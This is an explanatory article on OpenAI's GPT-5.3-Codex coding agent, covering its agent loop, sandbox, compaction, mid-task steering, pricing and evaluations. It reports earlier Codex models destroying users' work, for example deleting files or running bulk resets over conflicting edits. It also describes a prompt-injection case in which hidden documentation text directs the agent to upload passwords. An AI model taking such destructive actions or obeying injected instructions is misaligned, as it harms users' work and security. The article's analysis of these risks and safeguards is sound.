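# GPT-5.3-Codex: how it works as a coding agent and how it scored

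## What OpenAI released in February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex is a large language model for programming that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI built it for Codex, its set of products for software work. A programmer can give Codex a whole task, and the model reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a model that combines the strengths of two earlier ones: GPT-5.2-Codex's skill at coding, and GPT-5.2's reasoning and knowledge of professional work. It also runs 25% faster and can take new instructions in the middle of a task.

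Competition among coding agents was already close. Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude Code, announced Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex thinks deeper and wider about coding work*. OpenAI said over 1 million developers were using Codex.

### From a prompt to a finished change

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line, reading the results and choosing what to do next. The harness is the software that gives the model those tools, runs its commands and manages its text. The Codex products are one harness, and GitHub Copilot is another. The same model can perform better or worse depending on the harness.

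Suppose a programmer maintains the code for a small online shop. The project has tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer. One test has started to fail because the code returns $19 for two $10 items with a 10% discount, when the total should be $18. The programmer opens Codex in the project folder and types, "The discount test fails. Fix it."

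Before passing that sentence to the model, the harness adds descriptions of the available tools and a long set of standing instructions. Under the standard instructions, which OpenAI prints in *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model must carry a job through to a working, checked change and not stop at a plan. The harness also collects any files named AGENTS.md, where a team can write its own rules, such as how to run the tests. It inserts the general files first and those from the deepest folder last, and the later ones take precedence.

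The model first outputs a tool call, which is structured text that requests a command. Here, the command runs the failing test. The harness runs it and adds the terminal output to the model's input: "expected 18, got 19". The model then outputs tool calls, first to search the project for the word "discount" and then to read the file that contains the calculation. The code applies the discount only to the first item, so the model outputs a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add, and the harness changes the file. OpenAI trained the model on one particular patch format and strongly recommends that developers who build their own harness use its patch tool without changes.

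The model makes another tool call to rerun the test, which passes. It makes one more to run the rest of the tests, in case the repair broke something else. It then writes a short message explaining the change. That output contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

On a programmer's own machine, the agent runs all its commands by default in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes default settings that turn off network access and limit edits to the current project. If a command can't run within those limits, the user can approve running it outside the sandbox.

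Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. Developers who call the model from their own programs through OpenAI's API pay by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's page for developers, lists $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Each pass through the loop sends the earlier history to the model again, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price, $0.175 per million tokens, for repeated text that its servers still hold in a cache. If the discount repair takes five passes and uses a total of 17,000 tokens of new input, 53,000 of cached input and 3,000 of output, it costs about 8 cents. The new input costs about 3 cents, the cached input about 1 cent, and the output about 4 cents, the largest share despite having the fewest tokens.

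The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GPT-5.3-Codex has a context window of 400,000 tokens and can output at most 128,000. The discount repair would fill less than a twentieth of the window. A job that runs for hours and opens hundreds of files can exceed it. Codex then uses compaction, which replaces the long working history with a shorter one so the task can continue.

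Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. GPT-5.3-Codex has four levels: low, medium, high and "xhigh". Thinking tokens count as output, so a higher level costs more and usually takes longer. OpenAI recommends medium for ordinary interactive coding and high or xhigh for the hardest tasks. It ran all its launch benchmarks at xhigh, so the published scores come from a slower and more expensive setting than the one it recommends for daily use.

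### The line of models and the merge

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists codex-mini-latest, a model optimized for the Codex command line, in May 2025. OpenAI began releasing coding versions of GPT-5 and its successors that September.

| Model | Release | API access | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | 23 September 2025 | Coding version of GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | Coding model for long tasks |
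| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | General model |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | Coding version of GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | Coding model with GPT-5.2's general abilities |

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex with *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) and GPT-5.2-Codex three months later with *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025). ChatGPT subscribers got each coding model at least a week before developers with API keys, based on the API dates in the same OpenAI changelog.

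By January 2026, Codex users had two current models. GPT-5.2-Codex was a version of GPT-5.2 tuned further for agentic coding. OpenAI advertised it for long tasks, large changes such as moving a project to a new framework, and work on Windows. GPT-5.2 was the general model, and OpenAI still listed it in the later *Codex Models* for hard debugging that benefits from longer deliberation. According to OpenAI's *Codex changelog*, the command line and editor extension used GPT-5.2-Codex by default. Users could switch models with a typed command or a line in a configuration file.

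An analyst might need to fix a program that processes sales data and then turn the results into a presentation. In January, the analyst could use OpenAI's coding model for both tasks, use its general model for both, or switch models between them. OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex as a single model suited to both tasks.

The merge was only partial. GPT-5.2 stayed on the Codex menu. It also remained the reasoning model in ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not intend GPT-5.3-Codex for conversation. OpenAI's systems could also automatically route a request to GPT-5.2 if they detected an elevated cybersecurity risk, so users who picked GPT-5.3-Codex did not always get it.

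OpenAI has not disclosed how it combined the two. The announcement's phrase, "together in one model", could describe a new training run on both kinds of material, further training of GPT-5.2-Codex on general work, or some direct combination of the two sets of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI also did not give the model's size or describe its training data. The new model has the same context window, price and knowledge cutoff as those listed for its predecessor in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex*. These similarities would be expected if both were built on the same base model, but they are weak evidence because a company can choose the price and context window.

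OpenAI released a few details of the training. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex on NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 systems, and this was the first model it trained directly to find software vulnerabilities. According to the OpenAI system card, earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as wiping out someone's work, when the user edited files during a task. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, OpenAI therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them in place.

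### Availability, price and limits

On 5 February, OpenAI made GPT-5.3-Codex available to users on paid ChatGPT plans everywhere Codex ran: the Codex app, the command-line program, the code editor extension, and the web version, in which the agent works in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers.

GitHub, the code-hosting site, began adding the model to its Copilot assistant on 9 February. Subscribers to the Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise plans could use it in the Visual Studio Code editor, the mobile apps, Copilot's command line and its coding agent, though at companies an administrator had to enable it first. On 25 February GitHub (2026) announced access through Copilot Chat on its website and in Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development program.

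OpenAI made GPT-5.3-Codex available through the API on 24 February, 19 days after the launch. At launch, it had said only that it was working to enable API access safely. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous capabilities. The extra safeguards may explain some of the delay, but they cannot explain all of it, because GPT-5.2-Codex did not have that rating and took 27 days to reach the API.

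GPT-5.3-Codex has the same price per token as GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex* lists the first model in the line at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the later rates are 40% higher for both input and output. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex uses fewer.

GPT-5.3-Codex has a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, meaning its training data ends on that date. The cutoff for GPT-5-Codex was eleven months earlier, on 30 September 2024. A later cutoff helps in programming because software libraries change their commands between versions. If a library changed its commands in the autumn of 2025, the agent has to find the change in the project's files or through a web search. The model accepts text and images as input but produces only text. OpenAI does not let customers fine-tune it (train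 it further on their own examples).

### Succession by GPT-5.4

GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's newest coding model for four weeks. On 5 March 2026 the company released GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. OpenAI called it the first of its mainline reasoning models to incorporate the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and said the version number was partly meant to simplify the choice of model in Codex. GPT-5.4 became the recommended model for both code and everything else, including in ChatGPT. It supported up to 1 million tokens of context, though this was experimental in Codex. It cost more per token than GPT-5.3-Codex, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

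On 2 June 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex for people who sign in with a ChatGPT subscription, and many of them objected in a thread on the company's community forum. Several preferred its code to that of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Others complained that the newer models used up their allowance much faster; one said they had been able to work all day with GPT-5.3-Codex but now ran out in under two hours. People with complaints are the most likely to post in such a thread, and none of them offered measurements. GPT-5.4's higher rates are consistent with the complaints about usage, although OpenAI says that it needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.2 to solve a problem.

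OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra. It followed GPT-6 Astra, which reached the API on 3 September 2026.

GPT-5.3-Codex is still available in December 2026, through the API and through Copilot's company plans. Developers can call it with an API key, including from within Codex, until OpenAI shuts it down on 1 April 2027. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced the retirement and recommended GPT-6 Sol as the replacement. For Copilot Business and Enterprise, GitHub (2026) made it the first model with long-term support, which guarantees availability for twelve months from launch, through 4 February 2027. This gives companies time for internal security reviews, which can be slow compared with the pace of new model releases. According to GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), it also replaced the much older GPT-4.1 as the base model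 on those plans on 17 May 2026. The base model is the one an organisation gets if it has not yet approved any other.

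## How Codex carries out a long task, and why it ran faster

The discount repair took five passes through the agent loop. Suppose the same programmer wants to replace the shop's payment library, the ready-made code that handles card payments. The agent has to repeat the same loop for hours as it installs the new library, reads its documentation, edits dozens of files and reruns the tests after each change. It also needs network access, which the sandbox blocks by default, and the job may produce more text than the context window can hold.

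### What the model receives

The programmer's request is a very small part of the model's input. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) lists the parts of that input in the order they reach the model. He published the account two weeks before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Part of the prompt | Contents |
|---|---|
| System message | Text that OpenAI's servers control |
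| Tools | Descriptions of the tools the model can call |
| Standing instructions | Rules for how this particular model should work |
| Permissions | The sandbox's limits, and when to seek the user's approval |
| Developer instructions (optional) | Extra rules from the user's configuration file |
| Project rules (optional) | The contents of any AGENTS.md files |
| Environment | The current folder and the type of command line |
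| Request | The programmer's message |

Each message also has a role, which determines how much weight the model should give it. System messages have the highest priority, followed by developer messages and then user messages. Codex sends the permissions as a developer message and the AGENTS.md files as user messages, so a team's own rules rank below the permissions.

The tools include a command line, a web search and a planning tool. The planning tool lists steps, each marked as pending, in progress or completed, with at most one in progress at a time. Users can add tools through MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to outside services such as a company's database.

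To measure how much all this adds, the independent developer 0xkato set up a local server that recorded each request from Codex and returned a fixed reply, as described in *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*. A 16-character prompt became a request of about 9,400 tokens, of which the prompt itself accounted for about 25. 0xkato used a later version of Codex with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the count for GPT-5.3-Codex would differ. The contents of project files appeared only in later requests, after Codex had read them.

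### One pass through the loop

On each pass, the model usually outputs some reasoning and one or more tool calls. A call to the command-line tool specifies the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. A patch names the file, includes a few unchanged lines to show where the change goes, and puts a minus sign before each line to remove and a plus sign before each line to add.

When a patch fails, for example because the file has changed since the model read it, the harness prompts the model to try again. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on a week-long investigation by OpenAI's Codex team into complaints about the older GPT-5-Codex. The team found cases where the model responded to a failed patch by deleting the file and recreating it. This usually works, but an interruption between the two steps leaves the project without the file.

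The model can request several tool calls at once. OpenAI's standard instructions tell it to decide which files it needs and then read them together. If the payment job starts with reading twelve files, the agent can read them all at once instead of one at a time.

The harness runs the calls and adds them, with their results, to the end of the history. Very long results would quickly fill the context window, so OpenAI recommends cutting each one to 10,000 tokens by removing the middle. If that removes an error message from a test log, the model has to run a narrower command to find it.

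0xkato followed a scripted bug fix through ten requests. The requests grew from about 9,800 tokens to about 11,900 because the search results, file contents, test output and patch all stayed in the history. In total they contained about 108,600 tokens, of which about 96,700 were repeats. At GPT-5.3-Codex's prices, this input would cost 19 cents at the full rate, or about 4 cents if OpenAI's servers still held every repeated token in their cache. A real session would add more text at each step, since the script left out the model's reasoning.

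Because each pass resends the earlier text, doubling the number of passes roughly quadruples the total text sent, if each pass adds the same amount. Bolin explains that caching keeps the model's computing work roughly proportional to the length of the conversation, because the servers can reuse their earlier work on the repeated text.

The cache works only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. So if the user changes the sandbox settings partway through, Codex adds a new message at the end instead of editing the original permissions. An early version of Codex listed the tools from MCP servers in an inconsistent order, which broke the match. OpenAI also reported that its engineers used Codex to find the cause of low cache hit rates while they adapted the harness for GPT-5.3-Codex.

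A turn is one request and all the passes that follow it. It ends with a message, which may be a report of a finished job or a question. GPT-5.3-Codex also writes short progress messages while it works, so the harness has to tell these from the final message. OpenAI's API labels progress messages "commentary" and the final message "final_answer". Developers who build their own harness need to keep these labels in the history. OpenAI says that without them, the model may stop early and perform significantly worse.

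Under the standard instructions, the model should also stop if it keeps rereading or re-editing the same files without clear progress, and give the user a short summary and any questions.

### The sandbox and the network

The model runs on OpenAI's servers, but its commands run on the programmer's own machine, except in the web version of Codex. On the programmer's machine, the operating system enforces the sandbox, using the built-in Seatbelt feature on macOS, and seccomp and landlock on Linux. Windows users can choose between a native sandbox and the Linux one. A command that tries to edit a file outside the project therefore fails even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

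According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex has a preset called Auto that lets the agent read files, make edits and run commands in the project folder without approval. Anything beyond that needs the user's approval. A stricter read-only mode lets the user discuss or plan work without the agent making any changes.

The payment job reaches these limits almost at once. To install the new library, the model requests a command that downloads it from a package registry, a public site that stores such libraries. The download fails because the network is off, and the harness returns the error. The model can then request the command again with a flag for running it outside the sandbox and a one-sentence justification. The installation has to wait until the programmer sees the request and approves or refuses it.

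Before a long unattended run, it helps to install the necessary packages or turn on network access. OpenAI originally gave the web version of Codex no network access during a task. It added the option after users asked, partly because an agent may need a missing package halfway through a job. For each project, users can now allow particular sites, block particular sites or allow access to the whole internet.

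The sandbox applies only to Codex's own command-line tool. Web search comes from OpenAI's API, so the agent may be able to search for the new library's documentation even when its commands can't download anything. Tools from MCP servers are also outside the sandbox and need their own protections. If the programmer connects the shop's live database through an MCP server, the sandbox won't prevent a tool call from changing customer records.

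Outside text exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a page of documentation could include a hidden line directing the agent to upload the shop's passwords. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a successful attack could steal code, make harmful changes such as adding a hidden way into the program, or delete data. A sandboxed command can send the passwords out if it has full internet access, but not if the network is off. Allowing only the package registry is a middle setting, and OpenAI recommends limiting access to trusted sites.

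The sandbox's network setting doesn't cover the harness's connection to the model. In 0xkato's tests, Codex read a fake file of the kind programmers use to store passwords, and the contents appeared in the next request to the model. The same happened with files that Git, the project's version-control program, was set to ignore. To keep a file from OpenAI, a programmer has to keep the agent from reading it.

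### Compaction

After a few hours, the payment job's history contains hundreds of file excerpts, test results and patches, so Codex has to compact it.

*Codex Compression (Compaction)* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026) describes the compaction rules in Codex's open-source code as of March 2026. By default, compaction starts when the token count reaches 90% of the context window. Users can lower this threshold with a setting listed in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, but the code doesn't let them raise it above 90%. Codex checks the count before each new turn, and also during a turn, after the model has responded but still has more tool calls to make.

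GPT-5.3-Codex has a 400,000-token window that holds both input and output, and the model can output up to 128,000 tokens. If Codex reserves all 128,000 for output, 272,000 tokens remain for input and compaction starts at 90% of those, or about 245,000. If it reserves none, compaction starts at 360,000. Developers who use the API choose their own threshold, and OpenAI's guide for them, *Compaction*, uses 200,000 in an example with GPT-5.3-Codex.

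When compaction starts, Codex sends the history to a dedicated service at OpenAI, which returns a shorter list. The list includes an encrypted item that carries forward what OpenAI calls "key prior state and reasoning", and it can also include some earlier messages unchanged. Codex then adds the current permissions and environment again and continues. Programmers can't read the encrypted item, so they can't directly check what it leaves out.

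The process is easier to see when Codex runs with another company's model. According to sam-saffron-jarvis, Codex then asks that model for an ordinary summary of progress, decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any data needed to continue. Codex keeps the user's most recent messages, up to 20,000 tokens, and puts the summary after them. 0xkato recorded this version with a fixed, deliberately short summary. Codex kept the original request word for word but dropped the tool call and its output.

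Compaction leaves the project's files on disk unchanged. If the agent has already switched 30 files to the new payment library, it can still read those changes. But compaction can lose information that exists only in the history. Suppose that in the first hour the agent tried one way of handling refunds and found that it charged some customers twice. If the compacted history omits this, the agent may try the same thing again in the fifth hour.

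*You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates a limit of compaction with a simple example, in which an agent has to remember every result in a long series of coin tosses. If the compacted history has a fixed maximum length, the agent must eventually lose some of the results. Compacting a history that already contains an earlier compaction loses still more. The paper proposes saving every message in a separate record that the agent can search when it needs a detail.

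A nearly complete summary can also cause trouble. According to *CliffCompaction* (2026), a model with a mostly correct summary tends to treat it as complete and stops going back to the code or documentation, so small omissions build up. The paper proposes keeping exact excerpts of recent work instead of a summary, and dropping older excerpts at each new compaction. The drawback is that the agent loses all direct information from early in the job.

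Suppose Codex compacts once for every 100,000 tokens of new history. Over a run of 5 million tokens, it does so about 50 times:

5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 50

Small losses at each compaction can add up. If a detail that exists only in the history had, for illustration, a 98% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving all 50 would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. With one compaction per 250,000 tokens, there would be 20, and the chance would be about 67%. Important details probably survive more often than trivial ones, and the agent can recover many of them from the files.

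OpenAI saw this effect in its older system, where Codex prompted the model to summarize the conversation when the window was nearly full, then cleared the history and started again from the summary. Tibo reported in October 2025 that performance in OpenAI's tests fell with more compactions in a session. The team changed the method to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning that long conversations and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

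GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the following month, was the first model that OpenAI trained to work across several context windows through compaction. With earlier models, the harness added compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the model can work coherently over millions of tokens and that it worked on some internal test tasks for more than 24 hours. GPT-5.3-Codex also uses compaction, which OpenAI credits with keeping the model's work coherent over long tasks.

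The training probably reduced the damage but may not have removed all of it. In March 2026, a month after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Codex still showed a similar accuracy warning whenever a user started compaction by hand. OpenAI may have left old text in place, but the warning also fits the coin-toss argument, which applies to any model with a limited history.

Most Codex sessions are too short to need compaction. *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?*, from the University of Washington's SyFI TraceLab project, examined 2,739 recorded Codex sessions and found at least one compaction in 17.4% of them. It identified compactions from sudden drops in the length of the model's input. Sessions with at least one compaction had about four on average, and 99% of them had 37 or fewer, so a run with 50 would be very unusual. About 82% of the compactions happened while the agent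 was working through tool calls, without a new message from the user. The sessions weren't limited to GPT-5.3-Codex, so these figures describe Codex use in general.

### What "25% faster" means

In its launch announcement, OpenAI says it was running GPT-5.3-Codex 25% faster "for Codex users" because it had improved its infrastructure and its inference software, which runs a trained model to produce output. The opening of the announcement describes the model as "25% faster" without this explanation. The announcement also omits how OpenAI measured the gain and which model it used for comparison, though that was probably GPT-5.2-Codex.

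"25% faster" most naturally means that the model produces 25% more tokens per second. The same output then takes 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 of the time, or 20% less. Suppose part of the payment job took 40 minutes before the change, with 30 minutes for the model's output and 10 for running the shop's tests. The output now takes 24 minutes, but the tests still take 10 because they run on the programmer's machine.

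| Case | Model output | Tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 min | 10 min | 40 min |
| 25% more tokens per second | 24 min | 10 min | 34 min |
| 25% more tokens per second and 20% fewer tokens | 19.2 min | 10 min | 29.2 min |

The whole job takes 34 minutes instead of 40, a saving of 15% rather than 25%. Projects with slow tests save even less. If output takes 10 minutes and tests take 30, the total falls from 40 minutes to 38.

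In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), OpenAI estimates a task's duration by adding up the time spent generating output, processing input, running tools, and waiting on the network. Better infrastructure could shorten all of these except running tools. OpenAI didn't say how much each contributed to the 25% speedup.

The last row of the table includes OpenAI's separate claim that GPT-5.3-Codex needs fewer tokens. OpenAI says in the announcement that the model achieved its coding benchmark results with fewer tokens than any earlier model, and in the developer guide that it uses fewer thinking tokens for a given task. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the reduction in the text of either document, so the 20% in the table is only an example. For scale, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used 30% fewer thinking tokens than GPT-5.1-Codex on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with both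 models at medium effort.

The two gains multiply. Producing 20% fewer tokens at 1.25 times the speed takes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the original time. API customers pay by the token, so at the same price per token, using fewer tokens lowers their bill but faster output does not.

There is little independent evidence on speed. The price-comparison site CloudPrice lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 88.2 tokens per second, with a wait of about 57 seconds before the first token. Confirming the claimed 25% speedup would require measuring the old and new systems under the same conditions, which this single reading doesn't do. It is also unclear which reasoning effort setting was used, and the long wait may include time the model spent thinking.

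A week after the launch, OpenAI announced further improvements to the harness and the API. Codex could now keep one connection open instead of making a new one for each request. Together with other changes, this cut the overhead of each exchange between Codex and the servers by 80% and the wait for the first token by half. OpenAI first turned on the persistent connection for a smaller model and planned to make it the default for all models soon. In a long job with 300 passes that each lose half a second to this overhead, the 80% cut would save two minutes.

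That smaller model was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI released on 12 February 2026 as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers. It produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras's AI chip, the Wafer Scale Engine 3. That is over 11 times CloudPrice's figure for the full model. OpenAI built Spark for quick edits while the programmer watches, and gave up several abilities to make it faster. Its context window is 128,000 tokens instead of 400,000, and it can't take images as input. By default it makes small, targeted edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*, which reported figures from OpenAI's charts, Spark scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, while the full model scored 77.3%. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software projects, Spark was about as accurate as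 the full model but took two to three minutes per task instead of 15 to 17. Spark would therefore be better suited to rewording the shop's checkout button than to replacing its payment library.

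## Directing the model while it works

During a run of several hours, the programmer may notice a mistake or remember something the request left out. Steering means sending the model new instructions while it is working, without restarting the task. OpenAI presented it as a main feature of GPT-5.3-Codex, though the harness provides most of the mechanism.

### Queued and inserted messages

When a message arrives during a turn, a harness can either queue it until the turn ends or insert it into the current turn, where the model reads it on the next pass through the agent loop.

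Before GPT-5.3-Codex launched, Codex's command-line program queued every message by default and offered steering as an experimental option. The release that added the model made steering the default. Enter sends a message at once and Tab queues it, as described in *Make steer stable by default*. In the Codex app, users can choose between steering and queuing under Settings > General > Follow-up behavior.

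Even when the user presses Enter, the message doesn't reach the model immediately. The model works through each pass from the input it received at the start, so the harness holds the new message until the next request. Codex collected waiting messages at the start of each pass (jgershen-oai, 2026, *Defer steering until after sampling the model post-compaction*). *Steering and queueing* describes a similar design in GitHub's own agent software. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, the message takes effect after that call finishes. If the turn ends first, the message moves to the queue.

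Suppose the programmer has asked Codex to refactor the shop's payment code, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does. The code has an API, a set of functions that other programs call. One of them is `charge_card`, which the shop's mobile app uses. Codex is replacing it with a new function, `create_payment`, across 24 files. After 12 files the programmer realizes the mobile app will break, types "keep the old API" and presses Enter.

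At that moment the model is partway through a patch for the thirteenth file. It finishes the patch and requests a test run, and the harness carries out both. The message waits until the tests finish, even if they take three minutes. The harness then adds the test results and the message to the end of the history and sends everything to the model. The history still holds the original request and the thirteen edits, so the model can identify what it has removed. It might restore `charge_card` as a short function that calls `create_payment`, correct the files it has already changed, and continue with the remaining eleven files.

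Pressing Tab would have queued the same four words, and the agent would have read them only after changing all 24 files and writing its final message. Queueing is better for follow-up work, such as "then update the documentation". The queue can also hold commands, including the one that starts a code review, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*.

Steering does not by itself undo what the model has already done. *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends pressing Enter to send urgent messages, such as an order not to modify a certain file. But if the model has already output a patch for that file, the harness will probably apply it before the model sees the order, so stopping the turn is safer. Wording also matters, because OpenAI's standard instructions favor reasonable assumptions over questions. If a message says "Keep the old API", which could mean keeping it alongside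 the new one or abandoning the new one, the model will probably pick one meaning and carry on.

Steering had several bugs in its first months. At launch, the app steered by requesting a new turn while the old one was still running. Lin (2026), in *Commit graph*, wrote that this had "some really weird quirks" and added a dedicated way to put a message into a running turn. In the command-line program, pressing Enter while the model was generating could still queue a message. Cunningham (2026), in *tui*, fixed that on 3 March, two days before GPT-5.4 came out. So for nearly all of GPT-5.3-Codex's four weeks as OpenAI's newest coding model, an instruction sent during a refactor, such as "keep the old API", could arrive after the refactor was finished.

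If Codex compacted the history while a message was waiting, it placed the message directly after the compacted history, where it looked like the newest task. The model could then treat "keep the old API" as the whole job and not resume the refactor. In April, jgershen-oai changed the order so that the model continues its interrupted work for one pass before it receives the message.

Other harnesses handled messages differently. In the code editor Cursor, a user running GPT-5.3-Codex found that queued messages waited until the turn ended. A reply in *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models* confirmed that this was expected for all models and mentioned a separate shortcut for sending a message immediately.

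OpenAI has since added steering to its API, but only for the GPT-6 family, according to its *Mid-turn steering*. With those models, the server can end a response early, after the current output item is finished. Developers who use GPT-5.3-Codex in their own harness have to insert messages between requests themselves.

The model itself has to fit an instruction that arrives mid-task into the work it has already done. OpenAI didn't publish a test of how well GPT-5.3-Codex does this.

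### Progress updates and the supervision argument

Programmers can correct a run only if they can see where it is going. GPT-5.3-Codex writes its own progress updates as it works, and developers can change their style with instructions. Earlier Codex models also displayed updates, but the system generated them and developers couldn't adjust them through the prompt.

OpenAI tuned the timing, length and content of these messages. Before its first tool call, the model should acknowledge the request in one sentence and give its plan in one or two. After that it should write an update every one to three steps, and never go more than six steps or ten tool calls without one. Most updates should be one or two sentences covering the results so far, the next few steps and any open questions. During the refactor, one might read: "Checkout now uses `create_payment` and its tests pass. Next I'll convert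 refunds and remove `charge_card`." The second sentence gives the programmer a chance to object before the model removes the function.

Users can choose between a "friendly" personality, which explains and reassures more, and a terser "pragmatic" one. OpenAI lists several faults it was tracking, including updates that read like a log, repeated phrases such as "Good catch", and long delays before the first useful action. Its developer guide gives conflicting advice on prompting for updates. One part explains how to do it, while the migration steps recommend removing all such prompting because it can make the model stop early. The migration advice may be left over from earlier models.

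OpenAI's argument for letting users direct the model while it works is that, as agents become more capable, the limit is less what they can do than how easily people can direct and supervise many of them in parallel. If one agent can work for an hour without help, a programmer can start five, but then has to keep track of five jobs.

Updates help a programmer supervise agents only up to a point, because someone has to read them. At one update every three steps, a job of 300 steps produces 100 updates, and five such jobs produce 500. An early update can save hours of work if it exposes a wrong assumption, but it helps little if the agent was going to get the job right anyway. OpenAI gave no figures for how many agents a person could supervise, with or without the new features.

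Some users wanted to supervise less. In *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review*, Shumer (2026) praised the model for running for hours without getting confused and for filling gaps in a prompt much as Shumer would have. For users who supervise less, how well the model guesses matters more than the chance to correct it.

### Training on conflicting edits

The programmer can also intervene by editing the files directly. While the agent works through the refactor, the programmer might restore `charge_card`. The agent then finds a change it didn't make, which conflicts with its plan.

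Earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions in this situation. Commands that discard work in bulk are the most dangerous. OpenAI notes that a simple request such as "reset the branch" can lead to `git reset --hard`, which returns the project's files to the last version saved in Git. If the programmer hasn't yet saved the restored function there, the command deletes it.

OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user and rewarded the model for leaving that user's edits in place. OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighed this reward against finishing the task, which matters because an agent can protect a user's edits by doing very little.

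OpenAI also added instructions to the command-line program for the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before it proceeds. The standard prompt in OpenAI's developer guide is stricter, requiring the model to stop immediately and ask if it notices unexpected changes. This protects the programmer's work, but an overnight run could sit idle until morning because another program changed a file.

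OpenAI built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the results, along with those of a harder test that uses long runs in which the agent has to reverse its own changes and leave the user's work intact. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
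|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Preserves the user's work (harder test) | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Reverses its own changes perfectly (harder test) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

On the original test, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.88, which halved the shortfall from a perfect score. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the gain but said the remaining 12% was too much for users to relax. Since a few commands cause most of the serious losses, thezvi suggested making the model stop and check before running any of them.

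GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse on the harder test, scoring below its predecessor on both measures. This is probably because its training taught it to leave unfamiliar edits alone during ordinary work, but not to tell its own edits from the user's when the task calls for removing things. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 on that kind of task, and its scores rose. Asking GPT-5.3-Codex to "undo everything you did" after a long shared session would be risky unless the programmer had first saved a copy.

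### Did working with it improve?

OpenAI's evidence comes from alpha testing, before the model's release. A researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per turn. The model wrote several regex classifiers, which sort text by matching patterns of characters, to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how often users responded positively or negatively, and how far each task had progressed. It then ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. OpenAI says users were happier and the agent made more progress per turn, with fewer clarifying questions.

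OpenAI published no numbers with this, not even the size of the change or the number of sessions. The model under study wrote the rules, applied them and drew the conclusion. The method is also crude. A rule that looks for "great" would count "great, now the checkout is broken" as praise. A rule that looks for reports of finished steps could favor GPT-5.3-Codex for writing more progress updates, even if it did no more work. OpenAI doesn't mention checking for such errors by having people label a sample of sessions.

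The drop in questions could mean that the model understood its users better or that it guessed more often. Testers probably knew they were using a new model, and improvements to the harness could have affected the results. OpenAI reports that the alpha data contained many "unusual and counter-intuitive results" because the model differed so much from its predecessors, which is a reason to distrust a simple comparison of word patterns between them.

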